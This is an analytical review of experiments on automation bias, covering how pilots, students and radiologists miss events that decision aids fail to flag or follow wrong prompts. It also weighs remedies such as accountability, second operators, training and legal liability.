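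Students who believed the aid improved accuracy were correct, at least for the group as a whole. But an aid can improve a person's overall score and still fail on a particular event.

Students underestimated the aid, so overconfidence in it does not explain their errors well. On average, they thought that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They also put the accuracy of its prompts at 82%, when the true figure was about 94%. Believing that the aid missed nearly one event in five gave them a strong reason to keep looking at the gauges, but they still missed 41% of the events it didn't announce. Warning these students about the aid's true reliability would have meant telling them that it was better than they thought.

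Skitka's report contradicts itself on how these estimates relate to errors. According to the text, the students who considered the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, a result described as part of a "somewhat contradictory picture". In the table of correlations, however, students who considered the aid less reliable tended to make fewer errors. Estimates of how often the aid had missed events correlated at −0.32 with omissions and −0.28 with commissions. Estimates of how often it had given wrong prompts correlated at −0.35 with omissions and −0.44 with commissions, and only these last two correlations were statistically significant.

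The text probably misreads the minus signs. If the table is right, there is no contradiction, because the students who made more errors thought the aid failed less, found it more helpful and left more of the work to it.

Even so, these correlations can't show that distrust prevents errors. Students answered the questions after the flights, and those who had checked the gauges more often would have caught the aid failing more often, which could have lowered their opinion of it. A student who realised they had ignored the gauges might also have explained this afterwards by saying that the aid was responsible for watching them. With 39 students, the size of each correlation is also quite uncertain.

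In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka attributed some of the behaviour to people's liking for shortcuts. The article lists other possible causes, including a tendency to treat the computer as an authority that is smarter than its user. Obedience to authority plausibly explains why people follow a wrong prompt, but it explains omissions less well, because an aid that displays nothing gives no instruction to obey. Off-loading responsibility also correlated more strongly with commission errors than with omissions, which suggests that the two kinds of error may have partly different causes, although the sample is too small to be sure that the correlations differ.

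### Professional pilots and phantom memory

Airline pilots have far more practice than undergraduates at comparing instruments, and much more reason to take engine problems seriously. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show such a fire.

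Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire after the trial, they said that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if nothing else indicated a fire.

The pilots may have believed that they had followed their own rule. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, explains that pilots justified the shutdown with several other indicators they "remembered" confirming the fire, although none had been present. Mosier and her colleagues call this *phantom memory*. They found it in an experiment published in 1998 and again in a 2001 experiment in which pilots flew as crews.

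Mosier sees phantom memory as people perceiving what they expect. In a modern cockpit, pilots often cannot compare a reading with the outside world, so they have to judge whether the displays are consistent with one another. An experienced pilot knows what an engine fire should look like on the instruments and may fill in the missing parts. Mosier therefore suggests that experience can be a disadvantage.

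That is plausible, but the false memories alone don't establish it. The pilots described the indicators after they had shut down the engine. They may have seen that the other instruments were normal, or not looked at them, and constructed the memory later to make sense of the shutdown. Researchers would have to compare these pilots with less experienced ones in the same situation to find out whether experience makes the problem worse.

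Phantom memory makes it less reliable to investigate an error by asking people what they checked. A pilot could sincerely report having seen confirming evidence that was never there. After an omission error, an operator might similarly misremember the gauges as normal, although the pilots' false memories concerned an alert rather than the absence of one. Eye tracking or a record of which displays the operator opened would be more trustworthy than either person's account.

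The false fire produced a commission error. The pilots' flights also included events that the automation failed to announce, and the pilots missed some of these, which shows that professional experience doesn't eliminate such misses. But the pilots' experiment had no comparison without the automation, so some of their misses could have been ordinary lapses. The evidence that automation causes misses comes largely from the student experiment, which, according to Aviation Today, was the first to compare cockpit tasks directly with and without a computer's help. In that experiment, students working without the aid missed almost nothing.

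Aviation Today mentions a study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. This suggests that the automation made a shutdown more likely.

Checking is also harder in real cockpits than it was in the student simulation. The students' gauges were always visible, and a red zone meant the same thing every time. Mosier points out that in modern aircraft the relevant data may be hidden beneath a simple-looking display, and that the same number can mean different things in different modes. A pilot may therefore have to find the right page and work out what the data mean before noticing that the automation has missed something. In this respect, the students' omission rate could understate the danger.

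Pilots investigate when they notice that their instruments disagree. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, pilots who received conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more often. When they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, tended to miss relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. But the pilots began this extra checking after they had noticed a conflict, and when an aid misses an event, it gives them no cue to look for one.

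### Wrong aids and silent aids

The students made more commission errors than omission errors when they had equal opportunity to make both. They followed 65% of the wrong prompts and missed 41% of the unflagged events. A second experiment by Skitka used the same simulation to test two-person crews and training. Commission errors again outnumbered omission errors, with averages of 3.25 and 1.85 out of six.

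How often each error occurs in practice also depends on how often the aid creates an opportunity for it. At the rates in the first experiment, an aid would have to miss more than about 1.6 events for every wrong prompt for omission errors to be more common. Many warning systems give more wrong prompts than they miss events, but people may learn to dismiss their alerts, so the 65% error rate for wrong prompts would not apply there. The experiments therefore show which kind of failure people handle worse, but do not establish which error is more common at work.

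Wickens and colleagues compared the two failures in a different task. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process and had to diagnose its faults. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed once without warning, giving some participants a wrong diagnosis and the rest none. This design made both failures equally unexpected. Earlier studies of decision aids had not done this, so people in them may have coped better with one kind of failure simply because they expected it.

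When the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Both kinds of failure undid some of these gains. A wrong diagnosis from the aid greatly reduced people's accuracy, while a missing one mainly slowed them down and reduced their accuracy less. Wickens and colleagues concluded that a wrong diagnosis is a more serious problem than a missing one.

Their conclusion is convincing for people who know they have a fault to diagnose. A wrong diagnosis can make them stop searching before they find the real fault, while a missing one leaves them to find it themselves, and people who are used to receiving advice may notice that it hasn't come. The students in Skitka's simulation couldn't tell from the aid's silence that it had missed an event, because it was also silent whenever nothing was happening.

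Whether a slow response counts as a missed one also depends on the task. If a fault persists until somebody repairs it, the aid's failure to report it may only delay the repair. In Skitka's simulation, a response delayed by more than ten seconds counted as an omission error. Omission errors are therefore likely to do the most harm where the evidence soon disappears or the damage is complete before anyone looks.

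A higher error rate also does not mean greater harm. In the student simulation, an error of either kind counted as one event out of 100. In an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake, but the crew know they have done it and may be able to reverse it. If they overlook a real fire because no alert sounded, they don't know they have a decision to make, and the fire continues to spread. A wrong prompt would still be more harmful when the action it recommends is irreversible and the missed event would have been minor.

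Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident, so that people will be more careful with uncertain advice. This might help with a doubtful diagnosis, although the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments seem to have ignored a number that showed how strong the aid's evidence was. It would help less with omission errors, because an aid that displays something only when it detects an event can't indicate that it may have missed one. The aid would have to display its confidence even when it has found nothing, and the operator would have to keep looking at that display as well.

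## Experiments on accountability, a second operator and training

An employer who can't improve an aid can still change what its operator expects to happen after a mistake. Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's conduct to someone else. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, an explicit obligation that exists beforehand. An operator whose job includes watching gauges is responsible for watching them, but is accountable only if someone may later ask how they did it.

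Operators who make omission errors are usually already responsible for responding to the events they miss. Skitka's students knew they were supposed to respond to the gauges, and those who felt they could leave this responsibility to the aid tended to miss more events. They might have taken the responsibility back if they had expected to be questioned afterwards.

Research on how people judge one another gave some reason to hope that accountability would reduce operators' errors. Wilkins summarises experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received and thought more carefully and self-critically. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) compares the tendency to overweight first information to automation bias. The comparison fits commission errors better than omission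 errors, because an aid that misses an event gives the operator no first information to overweight.

### What a person has to answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of automation in an experiment published in 2000. Students flew simulated flights on a computer, and some had to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, the accountable students made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. Accountability helped when students had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

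Accountability can draw people's attention away from the gauges as easily as towards them, depending on what they have to answer for. A student who expects questions only about tracking has a reason to watch the moving target more closely and the gauges less. One who expects questions about speed has a reason to obey each prompt at once. Accountability for overall performance covers the events that the aid misses, and so does accountability for decision accuracy if failing to respond counts as a wrong decision. A workplace that measures only how quickly its staff deal with alerts makes them accountable only for the alerts, because its figures leave out the events that the aid missed.

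Wilkins suggests using this effect deliberately. The operator of a complicated drone can't attend to every part of it, so an employer might hold the operator accountable for the part that most needs human attention. Nobody had tested this when Wilkins wrote, and the operator would presumably neglect something else as a result.

A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins cites, found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. At work, people generally know those views. If a manager has great faith in the aid, an operator who misses an event that the aid also missed can easily excuse it by saying the aid showed nothing.

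Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. The other is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017). In it, 52 students searched images for enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters had made accountable.

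This is encouraging but only indirectly relevant to omissions. An identification error in combat can mean overlooking an enemy or firing on a friend, and Shah and Bliss present accountability mainly as a remedy for following the aid too readily. The experiment also had four combinations of aid and accountability, with only about 13 students in each, so a real difference between the two aids could easily fail to show up among the accountable students.

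Experimenters also usually stay nearby, which few employers can do. Wilkins therefore ran an experiment without an authority figure present. Forty people played a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both partners' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Believing that nobody is collecting data could change how people play for reasons other than accountability. The game also did not measure omission errors.

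No one knows how long the effects last either, as Wilkins points out. This is a serious gap for omission errors because experiments last an hour or two, whereas a good aid might go for months without missing an event. An operator would have to keep checking all that time because they expected an interview that never takes place.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In the 1998 experiment in which Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found phantom memory, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they performed and how they worked with the automation double-checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

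The correlation can't establish that accountability works only if people feel accountable, or that airlines should cultivate the feeling. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case instilling the feeling in a less conscientious colleague would change nothing. The feeling could also result from the checking, since a pilot who had just caught an automation error might well feel more accountable than one who had missed it. And the researchers looked for this pattern after the main comparison had shown no effect, which makes a chance finding more likely.

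The experimenters controlled only the imposed accountability, so it is the better test of cause and effect, and it had no measurable effect. The same caution applies to an earlier conference paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). They tested accountability as a remedy in two populations, but they describe the results for people who *perceived* themselves as accountable, who were not necessarily the people the experimenters had made accountable.

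The most plausible reason for the difference between students and pilots is that pilots are already accountable to an airline and a regulator for everything they do in a cockpit, so having to justify their performance to a researcher adds little. The students had no such accountability and only course credit at stake. If this is right, accountability will reduce omission errors most in jobs where nobody currently asks about them, and the student results will overstate its effect in jobs that people already take seriously. This explanation is still a guess, because a modest effect on the pilots could also have gone undetected.

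### A second operator

A second operator can help monitor and is also someone to answer to. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. They used the same simulation as before but flew four flights instead of eight, and everyone had the aid. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong prompts.

In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio work. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

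On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events (31%), and about half made at least one omission error. Pairs did not do significantly better or worse than individuals. The experiment had no unaided group, but students who worked without an aid in the earlier experiment had missed almost none of these events.

A second person should have greatly reduced the number of missed events if the two had watched independently. Suppose every student had the same chance of missing an event, and a pair missed it only when both members did. An overall average of 1.85 missed events would then mean that individuals missed about 2.6 and pairs about 1.1. With 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews, a difference that large would have been easy to detect.

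People may have watched less carefully because they had a partner. Skitka cites research on social loafing in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. If both members of a pair also relied on the same aid, they would have tended to look away at the same times. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and a co-pilot who saw a gauge in the red had to get the pilot to press the button within ten seconds. Either demand could have cancelled much of the benefit of a second person, even if nobody loafed.

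Because of social loafing, Cummings recommends that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision. Like Alberdi and colleagues, Cummings adds that a computer may encourage loafing even in a person who works alone. The pairs in the crew experiment did no worse than the individuals, so the experiment doesn't justify removing the second person. But it suggests that an employer shouldn't count on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Putting one person in sole charge of the gauges might work better, but the experiment didn't test this because the students all shared the monitoring.

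Two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a parallel experiment at NASA. That experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it does not show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

### Verification prompts and training

The crew experiment also tested a reminder and training as remedies. For half of the crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to every prompt. Separately, each crew received one of three kinds of training. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's prompts against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they *must*. A third group was also told that they must check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

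None of this significantly reduced omission errors. The word "Verify" and the order to check applied only to the aid's prompts, and an omission error begins when there is no prompt. A student could have checked every prompt against the right gauge and still missed all six unflagged events.

The prompt and the order also failed to reduce commission errors, which they at least could have prevented. The word "Verify" appeared with every prompt, right or wrong, so it didn't indicate which ones needed checking.

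Teaching students about automation bias did reduce commission errors. These students made an average of 2.59 out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for students who had learned only that they could check and 3.31 for those who were required to check. However, the evidence is weaker than it appears in the NASA report, which gives a test statistic of 12.80 although its averages and standard deviations imply only about 3.8. The lower figure still suggests that training made some difference, but it also means that the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance.

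The failure of this training to reduce omissions is more informative than the failure of the prompt, because the training did address omissions. Students were told to watch the gauges and the map even when the aid displayed nothing. A likely explanation is that they had to remember this advice unaided while tracking a moving target, whereas every prompt reminded them of the advice about prompts.

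If that is the explanation, a reminder should run on a timer instead of depending on the aid. For example, the display could prompt the operator to check the gauges every 30 seconds, or the operator could scan them in a fixed routine. Skitka's experiment tested neither, and people might learn to ignore a timed reminder just as they ignored "Verify".

The result is also consistent with a moderate benefit from training. Each kind of training was given to only 32 crews, and the number of omission errors varied widely between crews, so the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 1.3 errors, roughly two thirds of the average. If training had prevented a quarter of the omissions, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

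Published accounts disagree about what the training achieved. According to a 1998 conference abstract, it reduced omission errors among students. In their later journal article on the crew experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which agrees with the NASA report. The article and the full report are more reliable than the abstract, which may reflect an early analysis or a mix-up between the two kinds of error.

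### Who gets the blame when the aid and the expert both miss

In many jobs, being accountable means that people can be sued. Whether this encourages them to look for events the aid misses depends partly on how jurors judge someone who missed the same event as the aid.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 adults acting as jurors. They read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had no AI. In others an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. Each juror decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

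| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors did not judge radiologists significantly differently when an AI had also missed the abnormality than when no AI was used. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report p-values of 0.33 for the brain bleed and 0.77 for the cancer, so chance could easily explain both differences. But with only about 130 jurors for each version of each case, the experiment could not rule out that the AI's miss reduced the share blaming the radiologist for the brain bleed by well over ten percentage points, or that it increased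 that share slightly.

In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct alert, about 23 points more than when the AI had also missed the bleed. Half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist for a shared miss, so the law, as these jurors applied it, gives radiologists a reason to search unflagged scans. But it gives them a stronger reason to spend any extra time on flagged scans and to defer to alerts.

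Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiment, also argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to go along with an AI, because if they disagree with it and turn out to be wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. When they defer, patients face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate weakened the incentive for radiologists to defer to its alerts, at least in the brain bleed case, but it also made jurors readier to excuse a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI had missed. When jurors learned that only 1% of the scans the AI clears are abnormal, the share blaming the radiologist for such a miss fell from 50% to 34%. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks that learning the error rates reminds people that AI is fallible and so makes them more sympathetic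 to a fallible radiologist. That explains the effect well for cases where the radiologist overruled an alert. For shared misses, jurors may equally have reasoned that the AI's good record gave the radiologist a sound reason to stop looking, or that a bleed the AI missed must have been very hard to see.

The 1% figure is also a poor measure of how often the AI misses bleeds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the AI misses 10 of those bleeds. If it correctly clears the 980 normal scans, only 10 of the 990 scans it clears are abnormal, which is about 1%. A hospital could truthfully give jurors that number in defence of a radiologist who had relied on an aid that misses half of all bleeds.

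Some philosophers would be less forgiving than the jurors. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who assumes nothing is wrong because an aid gave no alert, without looking at readily available evidence to the contrary, is plausibly negligent. The two views may not conflict, because the jurors learned only that the radiologist and the AI had both missed the abnormality. They didn't know whether the radiologist had searched the whole scan and failed to see a faint bleed, which would be an ordinary mistake, or had skimmed it because the AI flagged nothing, which would be neglect. Cheng and Shroff note that the participants received fewer details than real jurors would. Evidence of how long the radiologist spent on the scan might have changed the verdicts.

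Other experiments suggest that following an AI's advice gives physicians some protection from liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about cases in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to German laypeople and physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

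In the scenario, an AI recommended a dose of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. When it recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought accepting the advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. On a seven-point scale, American laypeople rated acceptance 5.45 and rejection 4.74, while the German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. The tendency to judge people more harshly for rejecting sound advice is therefore not limited to lay jurors, although the differences are modest. However, the AI always gave advice, so the results are more relevant to alerts than to cases where an aid gives no alert.

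A radiologist's workflow also affects how jurors assign blame. In a second juror experiment, described by Penn State, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result displayed, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the experiment, leaves open whether jurors valued the second look or the initial judgement made without the AI.

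A hospital that adopted double reading to protect itself in such cases might also reduce omission errors. Radiologists would have to read every scan before knowing which ones the AI had flagged, so they could not skim the unflagged ones on the first reading. This resembles the provisional judgement that Alberdi and colleagues discuss and has the same weaknesses, including the time it takes. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether double reading would also reduce the blame when the AI misses the abnormality. If it doesn't, hospitals will have less legal reason to pay for the extra reading in the cases where it could prevent an omission error.

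## Experiments that varied the aid's reliability and the operator's workload

An employer can also try to reduce omission errors by changing the aid or the operator's other duties. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh varied both in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Twenty-four of them tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to notice for themselves.

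The automated routine caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the switching routine failed to detect 18% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 67% for participants with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Predictability is a more likely explanation for this than the number of misses, because the switching routine caught 72% of malfunctions on average, which lies between the two steady levels. A person working with a steady routine can settle into a habit, such as glancing at the gauges once a minute, and has no reason to revise it. When the routine gets better or worse every ten minutes, the habit soon stops working. A run of misses may also be more noticeable after a good spell. Detection rates alone can't separate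 these explanations.

The other 16 participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all of the malfunctions that the routine missed, whether its reliability was steady or switching. They had as much reason as the others to think that the routine usually worked, so that belief was not enough to cause omission errors. The errors also depended on having other tasks to do, because participants with three tasks had to take attention from tracking or fuel management each time they checked a gauge.

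Pilots in the drone experiment looked at the gauges more when their alert missed three failures in ten, which seems to conflict with the poor results with a steady routine. This may be because Wickens and colleagues had told the pilots in advance that the alert tended to miss failures. People who aren't told of an aid's weakness can discover it only by checking, and they tend to stop checking.

### Aids that miss events and aids that raise false alarms

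Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied only how many malfunctions the routine missed. The drone experiment compared two alerts that each made four errors over a set of missions with ten gauge failures. One missed three failures and raised one false alarm, and the other missed one failure and raised three false alarms.

During quiet periods, all the pilots caught every failure. Differences appeared when a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target through the drone's camera.

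| Busy periods | No alert | Perfect alert | Miss-prone alert | False-alarm-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 92% | 100% | 58% | 42% |
| Average response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 14.8 s | 23.3 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 4.0 s | 16 s |

Both unreliable alerts were worse than no alert when pilots were busy, but probably for different reasons. Pilots with the miss-prone alert looked at the gauges within about four seconds of hearing it. Most of the failures they overlooked were therefore probably ones that had not triggered the alert, which makes them omission errors. If half of the ten failures occurred in busy periods, these pilots overlooked about two of those five.

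On the same assumption, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert overlooked about three of five failures, although their alert missed only one in the whole experiment. They must therefore have ignored the alert for at least two failures, a result of too little compliance.

Extra checking in quiet periods may not help when it is most needed. Pilots with the miss-prone alert spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no alert, but Wickens and colleagues measured this only when the pilots had little else to do. Even then, the extra checking may have made them miss more of the small targets on the ground. They found 61% of these targets, compared with 89% for pilots without an alert, but with only about ten pilots in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

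The contrast was much starker in Dixon and colleagues' experiment with students, where each unreliable aid made only one kind of error. Students whose aid missed failures still trusted its alerts and responded to them in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with a perfect aid. Students whose aid raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert. They eventually accepted 93% of the true alerts, but also 35% of the false ones.

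Misses therefore did not weaken compliance the way false alarms weakened reliance. Stephen Rice and Jason McCarley found the same asymmetry in a later experiment, published in 2011.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might make people check the gauge while the aid is silent. Frequent alerts repeatedly draw attention to the gauge. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is unreliable in general. Or people may check the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert, but that should have made them respond faster, and they responded more slowly. If false alarms do make people distrust the aid in general, an aid with many false alarms could lower the omission rate by making people suspicious of its silence. The experiment couldn't test this because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure.

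The 5% omission rate with the miss-prone aid is a poor guide to ordinary work. The students expected misses, and they learned of each one almost immediately because the screen flashed green or red after every 30-second trial to show whether they had been right. An operator whose aid misses one event in a hundred may never learn of the miss.

The students had a low omission rate, but they also wrongly reported a failure in 18% of normal trials, compared with 7% for students with a perfect aid. They may have checked the gauge more often, but they had probably also lowered their threshold for reporting a failure.

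### Which kind of error designers should prefer

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their false-alarm-prone aid produced worse detection and slower responses than the miss-prone one, and tracking was no better. Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their experiments with a cockpit traffic display. Pilots complied with the alert less as it became more prone to false alarms, but a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved their accuracy and tracking.

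One possible reason is that a larger share of the traffic alerts were true. At the aid's more sensitive setting, 42 of its 58 alerts were true (72%), compared with 40 of 72 (56%) for the false-alarm-prone aid in the student experiment. People can reasonably comply with alerts that are true that often. But about 75% of the alerts in the drone experiment were also true, and busy pilots still responded to them very slowly, so the other tasks must matter too. A drone pilot in the middle of a difficult camera inspection has more to lose by stopping than someone who is keeping a target centred.

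Choosing an aid's sensitivity is somewhat simpler when only omission errors are considered than when overall performance is. The number of omission errors is the number of events the aid misses multiplied by the operator's omission rate. Suppose a designer makes an aid more sensitive, so that it misses 4 events instead of 10. Even if the operator's omission rate doubled from 30% to 60%, omission errors would fall from 3 to 2.4. But the operator might begin to ignore true alerts, and could easily miss more events that way than the 0.6 saved. A count of omission errors would not include those misses.

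### Whether aids stop helping below 70% reliability

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect aids and proposed that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, tested this threshold for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers.

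A meta-analysis combined 12 experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working without one. More reliable aids helped more, and aids began to help at an estimated reliability of 65%. This is close to the original estimate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the evidence is also compatible with a cut-off of 40%.

It is also unclear what counts as a case when someone calculates reliability. The drone alerts were "60% reliable" because they made four errors for every ten failures. If an analyst divided the flights into 100 one-minute periods, with failures in ten of them, and counted correct silences as successes, the false-alarm-prone alert would be right in 96 periods. Its calculated reliability would rise from well below the proposed level to well above it, even though the alert itself would be no better.

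Rein and colleagues had this problem with the conflict software. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted many aircraft pairs that the software had correctly left alone, and below the interval when they counted none. The same software could therefore seem clearly useful or clearly harmful. They recommended asking air traffic controllers which pairs were worth counting.

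A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how well people do alone. An aid that is right 70% of the time might help someone who is right 60% of the time but mislead someone who is right 95% of the time. In the baggage-screening experiment discussed below, novices did slightly worse with an aid that was right 85% of the time, because they were right 88% of the time without it. In principle, an aid should not harm anyone who can ignore it without effort, so if experiments find that poor aids do harm, it is because people give them too much weight or dealing with them takes time and attention.

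A more basic weakness of the 70% level for omission errors is that it concerns overall performance. An aid can be far above the cut-off and still make people miss events they would have caught alone, as Skitka's 88% reliable aid did. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable link between an aid's hit rate and its benefit. With 12 experiments, this is weak evidence that no link exists, but it leaves no basis for setting a safe miss rate.

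Participants in the experiments behind the 70% cut-off also had to be warned that the aid was imperfect or experience its errors in training, so the cut-off may not hold for people who have never seen their aid fail.

### What people learn from seeing an aid fail

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how experience with an aid changes the way people check it. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a master alarm came on and an aid displayed a diagnosis. To verify the diagnosis, participants had to click on the relevant tanks, flow meters or graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults required two to four checks, and the researchers could count how many of the necessary ones each person made.

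Earlier experiments by Jennifer Elin Bahner with Manzey and others had used the same kind of task. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one of these experiments, and 75% in another, followed a wrong diagnosis. These participants had generally skipped checks on the aid's earlier diagnoses too. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more prone to skip checks.

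In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. This suggests that demonstrating a single failure could be a useful part of training, and that it may work better than the verbal warnings in Skitka's crew experiment, which didn't reduce omission errors.

But experiencing failures doesn't fully protect people, because not every error comes from skipping checks. Manzey and colleagues also found signs that some people saw the contradictory information and discounted it. Others opened the right displays without taking in what they showed, which is called "looking but not seeing". Training that only increased the number of checks would do little for these people. For the same reason, a log of opened displays isn't enough to establish that an operator understood them.

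These results concern wrong diagnoses. In the life-support task, the master alarm alerted people to a problem, and they then had to decide whether to believe the aid's explanation. Someone who learned to check each diagnosis might still do nothing if the alarm failed to sound.

The experiments on false alarms offer some indirect evidence that distrust caused by one kind of failure can spread to the other. Students who had experienced many false alarms also checked the gauge more when the aid was silent, but those who had experienced many misses trusted its alerts as much as ever. Practice with wrong alerts might therefore help with omissions, but the students had experienced dozens of false alarms, and one or two in training are unlikely to have the same effect. The safer choice is to let trainees experience a miss and then show them the event they overlooked, because otherwise they may never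 know it happened.

Results with the constant-reliability routine in the 1993 experiment also suggest that experience alone has limited value. The routine missed malfunctions throughout the four sessions, but people overlooked two thirds of them and can't have learned much from misses they never noticed.

### More tasks, harder checks or less time

"Workload" can mean having several tasks, working hard to check each case, or having too little time. Experiments often change two of these together. The busy drone pilots, for example, had an extra task and only 30 seconds to notice a failure while doing it. The three can affect omission errors differently and call for different remedies.

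The 1993 experiment, the clearest test of how the number of tasks affects omission errors, found that these errors largely disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. But the review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in pathology, draws from this research the idea that the effort of verification may also cause automation bias. Reading a gauge takes a moment, but checking that a prescription is safe may require a doctor to compare several drugs, the patient's other illnesses and a reference book. Even a person with nothing else to do may prefer to rely on the absence of an alert.

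The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues also tested the effects of complexity and interruptions. Its nine cases were simple, simple with an interruption, or complex. Compared with having no aid, an aid that failed to flag the error increased the share of students who missed it by 33.3 percentage points in simple cases, 24.5 points in interrupted ones and 26.7 points in complex ones. Lyell and colleagues concluded that neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias.

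This experiment measured omission errors directly and compared aided with unaided work, so it deserves more weight than most of the evidence on workload. It doesn't rule out an effect of verification effort, because even the simple cases required some medical knowledge and a look at the drug reference. If checking a simple case was already too much trouble, making the case more complex would not change much. Lyell and colleagues later analyzed what the students had looked up and linked prescribing errors to reduced verification.

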